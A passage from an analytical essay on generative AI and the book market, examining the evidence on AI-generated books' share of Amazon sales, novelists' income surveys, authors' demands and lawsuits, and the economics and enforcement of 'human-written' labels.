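Whether generated books hurt writers depends partly on whether people buy them, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that they do. By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of copies sold in the sample. They also made up 31% of the new arrivals in each genre's top 25, which the researchers compiled from the sampled books alone.

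The study's sample contains only books released since January 2023, which makes its most striking figures less useful than they look. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per book fell by more than half. Nearly every book in the first quarter was brand new, but the last quarter included three-year-old novels that sold an occasional copy, so average revenue would have fallen even without ChatGPT.

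Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. In six of eight genres, books released in 2025 earned less on average around launch than books released in 2023. Among books with no detected AI text, average revenue fell in seven of the eight. Poor sales of generated books can lower the overall average without reducing any human author's income, but they don't affect the average for human-written books alone.

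The researchers describe all their comparisons as associations, which don't prove that AI caused the fall. Human authors also published more books, some of them presumably first attempts, and demand for romance or thrillers may have weakened for other reasons. The researchers point to fantasy and horror, the category where AI arrived last and had the smallest presence, and where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. That fits their explanation, but a change in fashion could also account for the rise.

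In genres where more books are available through a Kindle Unlimited subscription, human-written books' lead in share of sales over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers may be more willing to try an unknown author because they don't pay for each book. The study can't test this directly because the sales data don't separate borrowed copies from purchases.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI reshapes the market through scale rather than quality, which is true of the typical generated book but less true of the biggest successes. The best-earning author identity made $1.7 million in sales, before Amazon's cut, from only eight books with substantial AI text. One book made $643,000 on about 80,000 copies. Bestsellers like these threaten established novelists more directly than Hart's books do, at 250 copies a title.

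The publisher that supplied the data has an interest in the result, since publishers are suing AI companies and evidence of lost sales could help them in court. The figures may still be right, but the sales records are confidential, so the study is hard for others to repeat.

### What novelists say about their income

*The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 people who work in publishing. Of the novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income. Thirty-nine percent said it already had, though no one had yet measured these losses. A third used AI themselves, mostly for tasks such as looking things up. Respondents considered romance the most threatened genre, followed by thrillers and crime.

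The 85% figure is a forecast, and the 39% figure relies on novelists' own judgement of why they earned less. A novelist can see from her royalty statement that her income fell, but not whether the readers she lost bought an AI-generated book, a human-written one or nothing. Writers with a grievance may also have been more likely to take part. Many novelists depend on other work, such as copywriting and translation, so AI could make it harder for them to keep writing novels even if it takes no readers from their books. They can recognise the loss of this other work more reliably, because a client who stops hiring them may tell them why.

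The Amazon study can't confirm what these novelists reported, because only about 0.3% of its books came from traditional publishers and it examined sales, not advances, fees or authors' total income. The decline it measured was in self-published genre fiction, but the survey shows that writers outside that market also fear a decline.

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers of various kinds. Those who treated the technology as a collaborator reported being more productive and more satisfied but did less to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a rival worked harder at their skills and were less satisfied. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether the attitudes or the outcomes came first. Nor does a writer who produces more necessarily earn more, because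 if all her competitors become equally productive, she may have to write more books for the same money.

### What authors are asking for

In June 2025, more than 70 authors, including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, published an open letter to the five largest American publishers and the rest of the industry. They asked publishers to promise never to release books "created by machine", not to replace staff with AI, and to hire only human narrators for audiobooks. NPR reported that more than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within a day.

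If publishers kept such a promise, it would protect the commissions and advances they control, but it wouldn't affect self-published books on Amazon. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite figures showing that self-published books made up about 84% of the titles registered in the United States in 2025. A novelist whose publisher refuses every generated manuscript still has to compete with self-published ones in the Kindle store. The promise would also need a definition of "created by machine", so publishers would again face the questions raised by cases 3, 4 and 5.

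Authors also want to limit how publishers use AI on human-written books, as shown by complaints The A.V. Club summarised. In October 2026, Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* criticised publishers for suing AI companies while adopting AI themselves. The Authors Guild's model clauses could help, but a debut novelist is in a poor position to insist on them. The publisher keeps the savings from using AI unless the contract requires it to share them with the author.

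The largest payment to authors over AI so far comes from a lawsuit that a group of them brought against Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, meaning copying that American law allows without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees. Many authors have to split this with their publishers.

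The settlement therefore compensates authors for piracy and doesn't establish that AI companies must pay to train on books they have bought. It is also a single payment, so if a novelist keeps $1,500 of it and loses $1,000 a year to competition from AI-generated books, the losses will equal the payment after eighteen months. The settlement covers only books whose copyright was registered in time, which probably excludes many self-published romance writers, the group whose losses are best documented.

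*Novelist traces AI-written fake fan mail to a scam compound* (Entangled Text, 2026) describes a smaller but more direct financial threat to writers. A novelist wrote in The Guardian that he receives AI-written fan mail almost daily from people trying to charge him a few hundred dollars to promote his books. He complained that the software used to write the messages was trained on authors' work.

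Evidence of lost sales could lead to larger payments. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about training, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in 2025 but suggested that authors might win if they showed that AI-generated books were flooding their market. The authors in that case had offered no such evidence, and Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study as a first attempt to supply it. A court would still have to decide whether AI caused the decline they found and, because competition alone doesn't infringe copyright, whether copying the authors' books made it worse.

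The researchers also looked for signs that successful generated books reuse other people's language. They searched for phrases of five words or more that appear in at most five books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the top 200 with none, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The measure doesn't identify copying from any one book. Human genre writers are also closer to the models than to prize-winning novelists on it, which weakens the case for treating such reuse as a complaint against AI in particular.

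### Books that would not otherwise exist

Readers aren't necessarily worse off when authors' income falls. If a 400-page novel about a romance between rival lighthouse keepers appealed to only 300 Kindle Unlimited subscribers, and they all finished it, its author would earn about $516. Hardly anyone could afford to spend six months writing it for that, but someone who generates it in an afternoon can make a profit. Hart says most of her titles are designed for particular groups of readers after careful market research, and some of her 250 buyers per title may have had nothing similar to read.

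Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that readers may gain from greater variety and lower prices, so the overall effect on welfare is unclear. Readers gain most when a generated book fills a gap in the market. Another billionaire romance adds little, and it may push a better one down the search results. Subscribers also have limited time, so reading a generated book leaves them less time for other authors' work.

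Novels took months to write, which limited how many could appear and gave each a better chance of finding readers. Hart overlooks this benefit to other writers in arguing that AI removes the delay in writing a book but not the author. A novelist can produce more without the delay, but if it disappears for everyone, each novel becomes harder to sell.

She answers complaints about quality by pointing to her sales, saying that "readers don't read rubbish books; they return them." That is reasonable evidence that her buyers got something they wanted, but weaker evidence that they would have bought the books knowing how she made them, since she doesn't tell them.

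### What a human-made label is worth

Human authors could charge more, or sell more copies, if readers knew which books people had written. A "human-written" label can help only if it changes what a reader believes. Suppose a reader would pay an extra dollar to be certain that a person wrote her next thriller. If 95% of labelled books and 63% of unlabelled ones are human-written, the label raises the chance that a person wrote the book by 32 percentage points and is worth about 32 cents to her. If most human authors adopted the label, a growing share of unlabelled books would be AI-generated. Once only 20% of unlabelled books were human-written, the label would be worth 75 cents.

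A "human-written" label is worth nothing to readers who don't mind AI, and experiments found only a modest average penalty for stories labelled as AI-written. The label also adds little to a book by a famous novelist whom readers already trust. An unknown author probably has the most to gain. In Kindle Unlimited she can't charge extra, because Amazon pays the same for a page whoever wrote it, so the label would have to bring her more readers.

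If a label for human-written books increases what a book earns, sellers of generated books have a reason to use it falsely. For example, at a premium of 32 cents a copy, a generated romance that sells 250 copies would earn an extra $80 from a false label, or $70 after paying $10 for a certificate like the Human Authored mark. If cheating carries no risk, it stays profitable until so many labelled books are fake that the premium falls to four cents a copy, which only covers the fee. Honest authors then earn almost nothing from the label either.

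Fairly light enforcement could prevent this. If a cheat who was exposed lost the $2,000 the book would have earned, a 4% chance of exposure would wipe out the $70 gain. Scanning a small random sample of certified books would create that chance if the text came from an ordinary prompted model. The organisers would need more evidence than a detector's score before withdrawing a certificate, because a false accusation would harm an honest author far more than the label had helped her.

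The penalty must also apply to the person rather than the pen name. Hart has 21 pen names, and a producer with that many who loses one can continue under another. The Guild's identity check therefore matters more than its fee.

Even an accurate label wouldn't make up for the income lost by a novelist with small sales. At 32 cents a copy, an author who sells 2,000 books would gain $640, and a competitor might have spent less than that on an entire novel.
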